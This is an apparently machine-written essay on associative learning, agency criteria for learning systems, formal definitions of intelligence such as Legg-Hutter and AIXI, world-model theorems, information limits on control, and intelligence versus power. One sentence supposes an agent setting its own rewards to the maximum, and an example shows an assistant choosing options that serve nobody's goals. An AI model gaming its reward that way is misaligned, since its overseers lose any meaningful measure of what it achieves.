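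People often learn in ways that look more like forming beliefs than strengthening associations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Susan Carey in which an adult asked children for "the chromium tray, not the red one". All of them handed over the olive-green tray, and more than half remembered the new word later, after a single exposure. In other studies, people read about a man who broke into a building and seemed to ransack it. When they learned that he had gone in to save people from a fire, even their automatic reactions to him changed at once, which extinction could not explain.

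The deepest objection to associationism is that associations lack the structure of thoughts. A link between "birds" and "fly" makes one idea follow the other, but it doesn't amount to the thought that birds fly. Links among "Audrey", "wronged" and "Max" don't specify who wronged whom. Defenders of associationism can now point to artificial neural networks, whose connections look purely associative. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that a network trained on many related tasks could interpret new combinations of familiar elements about as systematically as people do. This weakens the objection, although it may show that associative connections can produce something richer than association.

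### Habits and actions

Thorndike's cats may have learned only to lift the lever whenever they were in the box, or they may have learned that lifting it opens the door. Either would produce the same behaviour until the cats no longer wanted the door to open.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) used devaluation to distinguish habit from goal-directed action. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and got another kind free. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned, and a control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, but no food came, those that disliked the earned food pressed less than the control group. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

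The food had to be withheld because otherwise the rats could have found out by pressing that the lever now produced something nasty. Without pellets, they had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing brought this food, and that this food was bad. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports a gentler version, in which mice drank their fill of a flavoured liquid for 45 minutes before the test. After limited training, the mice pressed less when full of the flavour they had earned than when full of a different one.

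*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with discovering that heavily trained rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. Their pressing has become a habit that the lever triggers regardless of the food's current value. A moderately trained rat that stops pressing once it no longer wants the food is acting on the value of the outcome.

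Dickinson argued in 1985 that practice produces habits only indirectly. A well-trained rat presses so steadily that it no longer experiences what happens when it presses less, and so loses track of the connection between pressing and food. Training in which extra presses bring little extra food also favours habit, even when it is brief. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports a result that fits this account. The rats earned alcohol after a varying number of presses, so pressing faster always earned more, and even after at least 100 sessions they pressed less when they had just had alcohol. Individual rats differed, however, and some became less sensitive to recent alcohol over time.

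### Stored values and world models

Reinforcement learning turns Thorndike's law into a method for training programs. The program tries outputs, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy to collect more of them. Model-free methods store an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step, the program moves this estimate by some fraction of the error

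R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ makes later rewards count for less. This resembles the Rescorla-Wagner error, except that the program's own estimate stands in for rewards that have not yet arrived.

Suppose a program must press a lever and then go to a food tray, and gets a reward of 1 only at the tray. If the fraction is 0.3 and γ is 1, the estimate for going to the tray rises over three rounds to 0.30, 0.51 and 0.657, matching the light's strength. The estimate for pressing the lever stays at 0 in the first round, then rises to 0.09 and 0.216 as credit passes back from the tray.

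Now the food becomes poisonous and is worth −1. The model-free program keeps pressing because its stored number for the lever hasn't changed, and only new experience of the whole sequence can correct it. A model-based program also learns a world model, an internal representation that predicts how the environment changes and responds to actions. It can follow the steps from lever to tray to food, use the food's new value and decide not to press. The model-free program behaves like the heavily trained rat, and the model-based program like the moderately trained one. Looking up a stored number is faster than working out consequences, so an animal has good reason to rely on habit as long as its world stays the same.

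### Butlin's criterion for minimal agency

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, asks what the least demanding form of agency requires. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that a system acts when an internal state that indicates something about the environment causes its behaviour because the system learned to use the state that way. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets qualifies. Butlin objects that this definition also covers AlexNet, a 2012 program that doesn't seem to pursue anything. AlexNet learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, and as it learned, an internal pattern that goes with pictures of pandas came to produce the label "panda".

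AlexNet's training supplied the right label for each picture, and its answers did not affect which picture came next. A program that learns video games from the score has to learn how its outputs change its later inputs, because a move that earns nothing now may be the only way to reach a place where points are available. In Butlin's view, this makes the program an agent. By his criterion, an agent produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning. That process must also use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and work to increase a specific kind of feedback over a whole stretch of interaction.

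| System | Agent? | Butlin's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Game-playing program trained on the score | Yes | It learned from what its moves led to |
| The same program after training stops | Yes | Its outputs still result from that learning |
| A copy trained to imitate its moves | No | The copy's own learning ignored consequences |
| A planner given a finished world model | No | It learns nothing |
| A program learning which slot machine pays best | No | Its choices don't change the situation it faces |
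| A language model trained only to predict text | No | In training, its outputs never affected its inputs |

The last conclusion doesn't apply to most language models people use, because developers also train them with rewards. If each word counts as an output, a model rewarded for whole answers learns how early words affect later ones, and seems to pass. The model is closer to the slot-machine player if the whole answer counts as one output and the exchange then ends. A model rewarded for completing long computer tasks passes either way, since each command changes the input it receives next.

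In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin adds a higher grade of agency. He thinks we can reasonably describe systems that use a world model to search through possible futures as capable of acting for reasons.

The imitation copy is the most awkward case. It could make exactly the same moves as the original, so anyone worried about what it might do would have no reason to treat it differently. Butlin accepts that the copy would still not be an agent, because he makes agency depend on history, and he says the same of an exact replica of an adult human when it first forms by chance in a swamp. His criterion is therefore more useful for explaining why a system behaves as it does than for predicting what it will do.

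Critics also question whether agency requires learning. Daniel Dennett asked Dretske why evolution or design could not take the place of learning. Butlin replies that thermostats and plants would then count as agents, but concedes that this answer is unsatisfying. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) counts bacteria and the Venus flytrap as agents because persistent internal states and biological objectives organise their behaviour. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a stricter condition than Butlin does. It treats the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently as the essential property of agency, which would exclude a purely model-free game player.

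Part of this disagreement is about words. Butlin says that his notion of a goal is not meant to separate goal-directed behaviour from habit. The rat that presses for food it now dislikes is still an agent performing an action in his sense, because it presses as a result of the food that pressing once brought. In Dickinson's sense, the same press is a habit, not an action.

### Do language models only associate?

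Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue in *How LLMs Might Think* that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. By their test, which the poisoned fish illustrates, a step from one thought to another is probably associative if only extinction or counterconditioning, and not reasons, can change it. They don't base their argument on the fact that neural networks consist of weighted connections, since such networks could in principle reason by rules.

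They apply the test to each way of changing a trained model. Further training on text works like extinction. A model that has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" stops doing so after training on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together. Training on human ratings works like counterconditioning, because a low score discourages an answer such as "that's a stupid question". Adjusting how randomly the model picks its words doesn't target any particular step of thought.

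Gottlieb and colleagues acknowledge that conversation is the hard case, because in-context learning, which uses only examples in the prompt, doesn't look much like conditioning. Given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, 3 and 7, for example, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9. But they argue that a reason can move a thinker only if the thinker believes it. A model's beliefs would have to lie in its connection strengths, which stay fixed during a conversation.

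That last step is doubtful. A person who can't form lasting memories can still hear that the train is cancelled and decide to take the bus. What a model has just read likewise affects its internal activity and everything it writes next, and it is hard to see why only permanent storage should count as belief. *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) adapted a laboratory task designed for people by repeating pairs of tokens in the prompts of six open models. The models' internal representations of the tokens changed, even though this kind of learning doesn't change the connection strengths. Models can evidently form associations within a single prompt, which also undermines the idea that everything they learn must be stored in the connection strengths.

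Evidence about the inner workings of models also supports the associative view. Gottlieb and colleagues cite a 2023 study suggesting that transformers, the networks behind language models, don't bind variables, meaning they don't apply one formula to whatever contents fill its slots. Classical logical inference requires variable binding. Lake and Baroni's result counts against the associative view, though their network had special training.

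Causal reasoning is a more direct test. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models did well on causal questions about common knowledge but struggled to discover new causal relations or estimate the size of an effect. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) suggests that a model can answer common-knowledge questions from associations between words, because people have already written, for example, that dropped glasses break.

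This explanation struggles to account for newer systems. No text explains the controls of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, yet GPT-6.2 Astra achieved a perfect score. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* describes models as projecting an imitation of reasoning that becomes more convincing as they improve. But if every success counts as better imitation, no experiment could show a model reasoning. Language models certainly associate, and much of their everyday fluency may come from it, but the evidence no longer supports the claim that they only associate.

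### Is association enough for agency?

Pavlov's dog predicts the meat but does nothing to get it. Classical conditioning therefore produces prediction without agency, even by Butlin's lenient criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Associationist Theories of Thought* points out that bare association does not include updating on consequences. Thorndike added this updating, which makes association enough for minimal agency, because a model-free program needs only stored estimates that rewards raise or lower.

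Goal-directed action in Dickinson's sense requires more. The rat must connect pressing the lever with food and food with sickness, and both connections could be called associations. But to plan, the rat must also know that pressing produces food rather than the reverse, and a mere link between the two doesn't specify the direction. Whether a learned world model still counts as association depends partly on the definition, but calling it a set of unstructured pairs would be misleading.

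Training for action can make prediction worse. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models tuned on human preferences predicted text less well than their base models, and that retraining them on prediction did not fully close the gap. This is probably because a system that acts benefits from making its own next steps predictable, while a good predictor must keep track of everything other writers might write.

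Of the six test cases, the thermostat and the robot arm fail Butlin's criterion because they learn nothing. The text-only model and the computer-using model have the same training history, so either both meet it or neither does, and giving a model control of a computer can't by itself make it an agent. The theorem prover qualifies if it learned from the checker's feedback on its own sequences of steps, but not if it only imitated human proofs.

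A devaluation test would classify the cases by their current behaviour. Halfway through a job, someone could tell the computer-using model that nobody wants the result any more. If it stopped, that would be evidence that the value of the outcome guided its behaviour, regardless of how it had been trained.

The paralysed person has learned from consequences all their life but produces no outputs to which either test could be applied. Adding 48 and 67 would count as an action on Butlin's criterion only if each intermediate result, such as 8 + 7 = 15, were treated as an output that the person's mind then uses as an input to the next step.

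## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

On the capability view, intelligence lies in using knowledge to reach goals, and a system is more intelligent the more kinds of goals it can reach. A rat, for example, uses its knowledge when it stops pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

### McCarthy's definition and Sutton's gloss

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, wrote the best-known short statement of the capability view. *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world".

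The word "computational" separates thinking from strength. Suppose two climbers want to reach the same summit. One plans better routes and the other has stronger legs. Both advantages make success more likely, but only the planning is computational. If the better planner also had stronger legs, they would reach more summits without being any more intelligent. The same is true of tools, money and a good starting position.

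"In the world" in McCarthy's definition does not have to mean the physical world. He discusses chess and theorem proving as AI problems, and quotes the Russian researcher Alexander Kronrod's remark that chess is AI's fruit fly. He also complains that chess programs substitute enormous amounts of calculation for understanding. This shows a gap in his definition. He admits that nobody could yet say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent.

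The definition also assumes that we can tell when something has a goal. In *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, defines a goal-achieving system as one that we understand more usefully in terms of outcomes than mechanisms. His 2016 essay *The Definition of Intelligence* takes the idea from Daniel Dennett, who held that whether something has a goal depends on the observer's stance. For example, someone who lives with a thermostat does best to think of it as trying to keep the house warm, while a technician repairing it does better to think about switches and wires.

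This does not make intelligence just a matter of opinion, because some descriptions of a system are more useful than others for predicting what it will do. Someone who asks a computer-using model to earn money can predict from the goal that it will look for paid work and try again after an error, but could predict almost nothing from its billions of connection strengths. Oddly, the test also implies that if engineers ever understood such a model as well as a technician understands a thermostat, they would have less reason to say that it had goals, even though its behaviour had not changed.

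Neither definition requires the system to have chosen its goals. A reader's comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* makes this point with the example of an intelligent servant, who pursues someone else's ends.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and other experts and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed this definition as a formula.

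They start from the usual loop of inputs and outputs but divide each input into an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. Rewards from the environment define the goal without any need to explain it, much as a trainer uses treats to teach a dog a trick. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one every time. If they are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess.

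The measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π), summed over all environments μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent's policy |
| μ | An environment: a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far |
| E | All environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
| V(μ, π) | The total reward that π can expect to collect in μ, from 0 to 1 |
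| K(μ) | The complexity of μ: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ, as in Solomonoff's rule |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence (Υ is the Greek capital upsilon) |

The limit on total reward keeps the sum finite without requiring a choice about how far ahead an intelligent agent should look. The usual way to keep an endless sum finite is to make each reward count for, say, 5% less than the one before. But an agent scored this way has little reason to look more than about 20 steps ahead, and some tasks will always require looking further ahead.

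Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A scores 1 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one, while agent B scores 0.5 and 1.

- A: 0.25 × 1 + 0.03125 × 0 = 0.25
- B: 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.03125 × 1 ≈ 0.156

A has the higher overall score although it fails completely in one of the two environments. Even with a perfect score in the complex environment, B would have to score more than 0.875 in the simple one to overtake A.

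Specialized systems score badly in the full sum. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very well in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher overall, because so many environments contain some simple regularity.

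Looking ahead raises the score further. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at a playground can rest at the bottom of a slide or climb it. Resting in round k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down in the next round gives 16 times the reward for resting in that round. Climbing and then sliding gives more than five times the total reward of resting for both rounds, but an agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom.

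The formula requires actions but does not specify their physical form. An action is a symbol from a finite list, such as "left" or "right", and it could start a motor or move a chess piece on a screen. The agent's body is part of the environment. A stronger arm changes what happens after the agent sends the symbol "lift", so it changes μ but not π. The formula therefore separates computation from strength, as McCarthy does.

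Legg and Hutter allow that a system with no objective, or no wish to affect anything, might be intelligent in some abstract sense. They set this aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequences. A defender of the informational view will find this dismissal hasty, because on that view a system can have an ability it never uses.

### AIXI, or prediction plus planning

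AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter built around Solomonoff's mixture, has the highest possible score. It starts by giving each environment μ in E its weight of 2^(−K(μ)). After each input, it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave to the input. This extends Solomonoff's method of prediction to environments that respond to the agent's actions. AIXI then calculates the expected total reward of each course of action across every possible future and takes the first step of the best one.

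For example, AIXI might face two levers after ruling out all but two environments. Only the left lever gives a reward in the first environment, which has a complexity of 2 bits, and only the right lever does in the second, which has a complexity of 5 bits. If both fit the past equally well, the first is eight times as likely, so AIXI pulls the left lever. If no reward comes, AIXI rules out the first environment and pulls the right lever from then on.

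AIXI's top score doesn't independently confirm the measure, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an agent ranking that Hutter had earlier designed to match AIXI. AIXI does clarify how prediction relates to action, a relationship Legg and Hutter set out in a table.

| | Ideal agent | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Passive environment (outputs do not affect later observations) | Solomonoff induction | C-Test |
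| Active environment (they do) | AIXI | Universal intelligence |

The C-Test, by José Hernández-Orallo, consists of letter puzzles graded by complexity, such as continuing the sequence a, d, g, j (the answer is m). Under the capability view, the informational view covers the special case in which the agent can only observe and predict.

### Objections to the measure

Like Solomonoff's rule, the measure depends on the choice of programming language. In a language in which the second environment of the example took 2 bits and the first took 5, A would score 0.031 and B about 0.266, so the ranking would reverse. In an extreme case, a language could describe chess with a single 0 and begin every other program with a 1, giving chess a weight of 1/2. Since no agent can score more than 1 in total, a nearly perfect chess computer would then have at least almost half the maximum possible intelligence,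 even if it couldn't play noughts and crosses. Legg and Hutter give the usual reply that switching between reasonable languages makes little difference, but their definition includes no criterion for which languages are reasonable.

Even with a sensible language, the simplest environments dominate the sum. Legg and Hutter defend this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. They describe a game in which a stranger points at twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?", handing over the note after each yes. By the thirteenth round, an intelligent player is saying yes every time. If the stranger secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes in that round, a less intelligent player who says no will survive, but only by luck. An intelligent agent makes the choice most likely to succeed given what it knows, and such choices score higher on average under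 these weights.

This is a good reason to give simple environments more weight, but it doesn't show that each extra bit should halve the weight. The choice of weights matters because people may do best in highly complex environments, to which their senses and brains are adapted. Legg and Hutter themselves wonder whether a human would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

Nobody can calculate the score, because no program can compute K. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition is different from a test, and compare intelligence with randomness. Someone could construct a regular sequence that passes any fixed set of randomness tests, so defining randomness by the tests would be a mistake. For practical use, they suggest replacing K with a computable quantity that also counts a program's running time, and trying the agent in a large sample of environments.

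Another difficulty is where rewards come from. Numerical rewards between 0 and 1 don't occur naturally, and an agent that could set its own rewards could give itself the maximum, which Legg and Hutter compare to taking drugs. They think a more accurate framework would put the goal system in a third component, separate from the agent and the environment.

The measure also doesn't depend on how an agent produces its behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent works this way, since a table that succeeded in enough environments would be intelligent by their definition. Chollet, who defines intelligence by the efficiency of learning, would deny that the table is intelligent, and McCarthy's complaint about chess programs suggests he would have been uneasy too.

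### What a capable agent must know

An agent that can reach many different goals presumably knows a good deal about its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a precise version of this. The paper responds to Brooks, the roboticist who attacked the physical symbol system hypothesis. He held that the world is its own best model, so a machine can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without representing the world internally.

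The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent sees the current state, has at least two possible actions and never chooses at random. Its goals are sequences such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or sets of sequences of which it must complete any one. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent must be competent up to some depth n, meaning that for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have, where δ is its failure rate.

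These assumptions imply that anyone who can watch the agent's choices can estimate the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The full set of these probabilities is a world model. The observer estimates them by offering the agent bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes. The agent must push it ten times, and its first action commits it to one of two goals: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times.

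| r | Chance of "at most r" | Chance of "more than r" | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

A perfect agent changes its bet when r reaches 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 can choose the worse bet when r is 6 or 7, but not when it is 5 or 8. It therefore first changes its bet at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model without looking inside the agent.

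If P is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the maximum error in the model is about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. So an agent that can carry out longer plans must contain a more accurate model. Rare events are an exception. If an event's probability is 0.001, the error at depth 101 can be almost five times that probability, so a capable agent may contain almost no information about a one-in-a-thousand accident.

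Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need such a model. To maximize its chance of a good outcome on the next step, an agent only has to know which action is best. It will choose that action whether it works 90% of the time or 30%, as long as the alternatives are worse. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect agent of this kind reveal nothing about the probabilities.

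They also tried the method on a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Most real agents see only part of their surroundings, and many choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that choose randomly, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent allowed to fail half the time could decide every bet by coin toss, and its choices would reveal nothing. The error still shrinks as goals get deeper, but the guarantee is weaker.

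The extension to partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. An agent could therefore reach such a goal without ever knowing it. In the proof, the best policy places its bet with the first action and then moves at random until it has visited the right place often enough, which works only because there is no penalty for slowness. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, even a perfect agent might not need to know the hidden states. The goals people give machines are probably closer to that kind, so the extension is less relevant to ordinary tasks than its title suggests.

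### Does the theorem unite the two views?

The theorem links the two views in one direction. Under its assumptions, any system that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must contain the predictive information central to the informational view, even if its designers did not intend this. The conclusion does not apply to a model-free program that has learned to press a lever for food, because it has only one goal, but a model-free program that could pursue any goal on request would have to contain a world model.

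On the informational view, intelligence requires more than containing information. Block's table would also pass if it listed a good action for every goal and situation, and one could recover a world model from its choices even though it never inferred anything. Richens and colleagues say that their proof shows only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The converse fails more plainly. Anyone who has handled a Rubik's Cube for a few minutes can predict exactly what each turn will do, and so has a perfect world model of it. The cube also meets the theorem's conditions. It has a finite number of arrangements (about 4.3 × 10¹⁹), a sequence of turns can take it from any arrangement to any other, and its rules never change. Yet most people who can predict every turn still can't solve it. They lack a way to find the right sequence of turns, and better predictions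 would not help because theirs are already perfect.

In much of mathematics and programming, the rules are also known and the hard part is the search, so the theorem is least informative about the domains where systems without bodies do most of their work. It is more informative about settings such as kitchens and markets, where the consequences of an action are hard to learn.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, treats predicting the world and choosing actions as distinct but closely connected abilities. One model can in principle do both, because a policy can be seen as a prediction of the next action. But a model trained on records of human behaviour will predict what people tend to do, which is the best action only if those people were good at the task.

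### Applying the capability view to the six cases

The thermostat achieves one goal in one kind of environment, with almost no computation. McCarthy allowed for degrees of intelligence in machines, so the thermostat can have a little. The robot arm has less, despite its strength. By Sutton's test, it is better to think of the arm as a mechanism, because an observer who assumes its goal is to build cars will predict its behaviour badly whenever no car body arrives.

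In the Legg-Hutter framework, the capability view does not rank the computer-using model far above the text-only model, even though the computer-using model can get much more done. Both have the same language model as their policy, and the program that carries out commands belongs to the environment, like the strong arm. McCarthy's definition gives the same result, since the computational part is the same in both. A ranking by results alone would put the computer-using model first, but it would measure the tools along with the intelligence.

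Sutton doubts that language models have the right kind of goal. In a 2025 interview he argued that a model of the world makes predictions and checks them against what happens, whereas a language model does not predict how a person will respond to its output. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that one can ask the model what it expects the person to say. Sutton has since put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. His doubts apply more to a model trained only to predict text than to one trained with rewards to finish long tasks. By his 2020 test, a model trained with such rewards has goals whenever its users can predict its behavior better from the task than from its inner workings.

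The theorem prover needs no body to pursue a clear goal in an environment that responds to every attempt. But it is a specialist like Deep Blue, so it would get a low universal score even if it could prove theorems that no mathematician can.

The paralysed person's Υ depends on where the agent ends and the environment begins. If the agent's outputs are visible movements, the person's policy is always to do nothing, and their Υ is no higher than a stone's. If its outputs are the commands that the brain sends towards the muscles, the policy is intact. Υ adds up how well that policy would do in every environment, including those where the commands would work, so the person scores as high as before the illness. The second boundary agrees better with McCarthy's definition, which leaves muscles out of intelligence.

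## Intelligence versus power over the physical world

A paralysed person can be as intelligent as anyone on the Legg-Hutter measure and still be unable to switch off a light. This extreme case shows that intelligence does not guarantee power, but people disagree about how much power a large gain in intelligence would normally bring. Some expect a system that thinks far better than people to cure diseases and build factories within a few years, while others expect it to spend most of that time waiting for deliveries, permits and laboratory results.

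### What information can do for a controller

Information theory gives an exact answer to a small part of this question. A controller is anything that acts on a system to bring it into a desired state, as a thermostat does with a room. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the system's state is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over all states x

A switch that is equally likely to be up or down has an entropy of 1 bit, and a switch that is certainly down has an entropy of 0. To guarantee that the switch will be down, a controller has to remove that bit. Control usually involves more than lowering entropy, but no controller can hold a system in a chosen state without lowering its entropy.

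Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* describes a controller that can either flip a switch or leave it alone. The switch is equally likely to be up or down at first, and neither action changes those odds if the controller acts without checking the switch's position. Checking first and flipping only when the switch is up always leaves it down, so one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy.

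A controller that sometimes misreads the switch removes less entropy. Suppose it misreads the switch one time in ten. The entropy of a 90–10 chance is about 0.469 bits, so looking at the switch gives the controller 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information. The switch then ends up down nine times in ten, which leaves 0.469 bits of entropy. The controller has removed 0.531 bits, the same amount it learned.

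Touchette and Lloyd prove that no controller can do better:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

Here ΔH_closed is the entropy a controller can remove if it observes the system, and ΔH_open is the most it can remove without observing it. I(X; C) is the mutual information between system and controller, the number of bits the controller's state carries about the system's state.

The blind term matters because some actions make observation unnecessary. Suppose the controller has a third action, pressing the lower end of the switch, which leaves the switch down wherever it started. The controller can then remove the whole bit of entropy without observing the switch. Similarly, a bulldozer driver can flatten a field without knowing where the molehills are. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the controller and its surroundings must still rise by at least as much as the system's entropy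 falls.

People often shorten the bound to "one bit of information adds at most one bit of control", which is slightly wrong. Suppose a dial has four equally likely positions, which gives it 2 bits of entropy. Action A moves positions 1 and 2 to position 1, 3 to 2, and 4 to 3. Action B moves 3 and 4 to position 1, 1 to 2, and 2 to 3. Without information about the dial's position, either action removes half a bit of entropy. A controller that learns one bit, whether the dial is in the lower or upper half, can always bring it to position 1 and so remove both bits, an improvement of a bit and a half. The bound still holds because *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* defines the term for control without information as the best result from any starting distribution, and action A removes a full bit if the dial is known to start in the lower half.

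Controlling a chaotic system can require a constant supply of information because small uncertainties grow. If the range of possible positions doubles every second, a controller with no stronger action available must gather at least one bit per second to stop the range from widening. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended this bound to other measures of success. The paper also applies information theory to controlling turbulence with jets at a wall that reduce the drag of the fluid flowing past it.

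A controller can't raise this limit by thinking, because it can't work out the position of a switch it has never observed unless the position follows from something it already knows. But intelligence affects how close the controller comes to the limit. A camera pointed at the switch may send millions of bits, and a controller that can't interpret pictures learns nothing about the switch from them. A better one extracts the single bit it needs. Even a perfect reasoner with a perfect camera has no effect on the switch if its only action is to leave it alone.

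### Empowerment

Empowerment measures the options that a position gives an agent. It is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to what it later observes:

empowerment = max I(A; S′), over all ways of choosing the actions

A stands for the actions and S′ for the later observations. If an agent has four buttons and each lights a different lamp, its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. This falls to 0 if someone cuts the wires or if all four buttons light the same lamp, because the agent's choice then makes no difference. With two buttons and a faulty circuit that lights the wrong lamp one time in ten, empowerment is 0.531 bits, the same as for the unreliable look at the switch.

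More actions don't always bring more empowerment. An agent that takes three steps in a corridor, each to the left or right, has eight possible sequences of steps, but these end in only four places (one or three steps to either side of the start). If the agent observes only its final position, its empowerment is therefore 2 bits, not 3.

*Empowerment* (2013) counts only the influence an agent can itself perceive. If you post a letter that starts a revolution but never hear about it, the letter adds nothing to your empowerment. This is odd for a measure of power. Other versions replace the agent's observations with the state of the world.

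The Legg-Hutter measure adds up one policy's results over many environments, whereas empowerment is the most influence that any policy could have in one environment. The agent's own policy doesn't enter the calculation, so a passenger who sits down at the controls of an airliner has the same empowerment as the pilot, although only the pilot can land the plane. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) accordingly treats empowerment as a property of the connection between agent and environment, and divides it by the energy used.

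Empowerment also does not depend on what anyone wants. Suppose an assistant must choose between two control panels for a patient. One sets a lamp to any of 1,024 colours and has an empowerment of 10 bits. The other has four buttons, which bring food, water, a nurse or a phone call, and has an empowerment of 2 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the lamp. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this kind of mistake can be arbitrarily large, because influence over things nobody cares about can add any number of bits.

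They compare empowerment with a measure that Heitzig and Potham based on goals. For each goal g that a person might have, let C(g) be the chance that the person would reach it if they tried. Their power is then

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all the goals

where ζ is a number greater than 1 that makes reliable success count for more. With ζ = 2, four goals that the person is certain to reach give 2 bits. Four goals with an even chance each give 0 bits, the same as one certain goal.

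Power over goals guarantees some empowerment. If a patient would get whichever of the four things they wanted 90% of the time, and the wrong one otherwise, someone who saw only what arrived could usually tell which button the patient meant to press. Fano's inequality implies that the outcome carries at least 1.37 bits of information about that choice, so empowerment over those outcomes is at least that high. But high empowerment doesn't guarantee power over goals. If someone rewires the panel so that every button brings the wrong thing, the outcomes carry as much information as before, but a patient who follows the labels never gets what they want. In simulations of small random environments that excluded both kinds of failure, the measures agreed on the best starting point only about half the time.

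In the rewired case, a clever patient would soon work out the new wiring and get everything again. The goal-based measure would then rise, because C(g) depends on what the person does as well as on the equipment, but empowerment would stay the same. Power in the ordinary sense seems closer to the goal-based measure, so intelligence can add to it, but only if the person can affect something through the equipment.

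### The case for separating intelligence from power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an influential case for distinguishing intelligence from power in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that "slippery concepts" such as intelligence and superintelligence have clouded the debate, and they propose unpacking intelligence into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, quotes their definition of power as "the ability to modify one's environment" in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor think that power determines AI's effects, and that the history of technology is a better guide to power than comparisons of intelligence between species.

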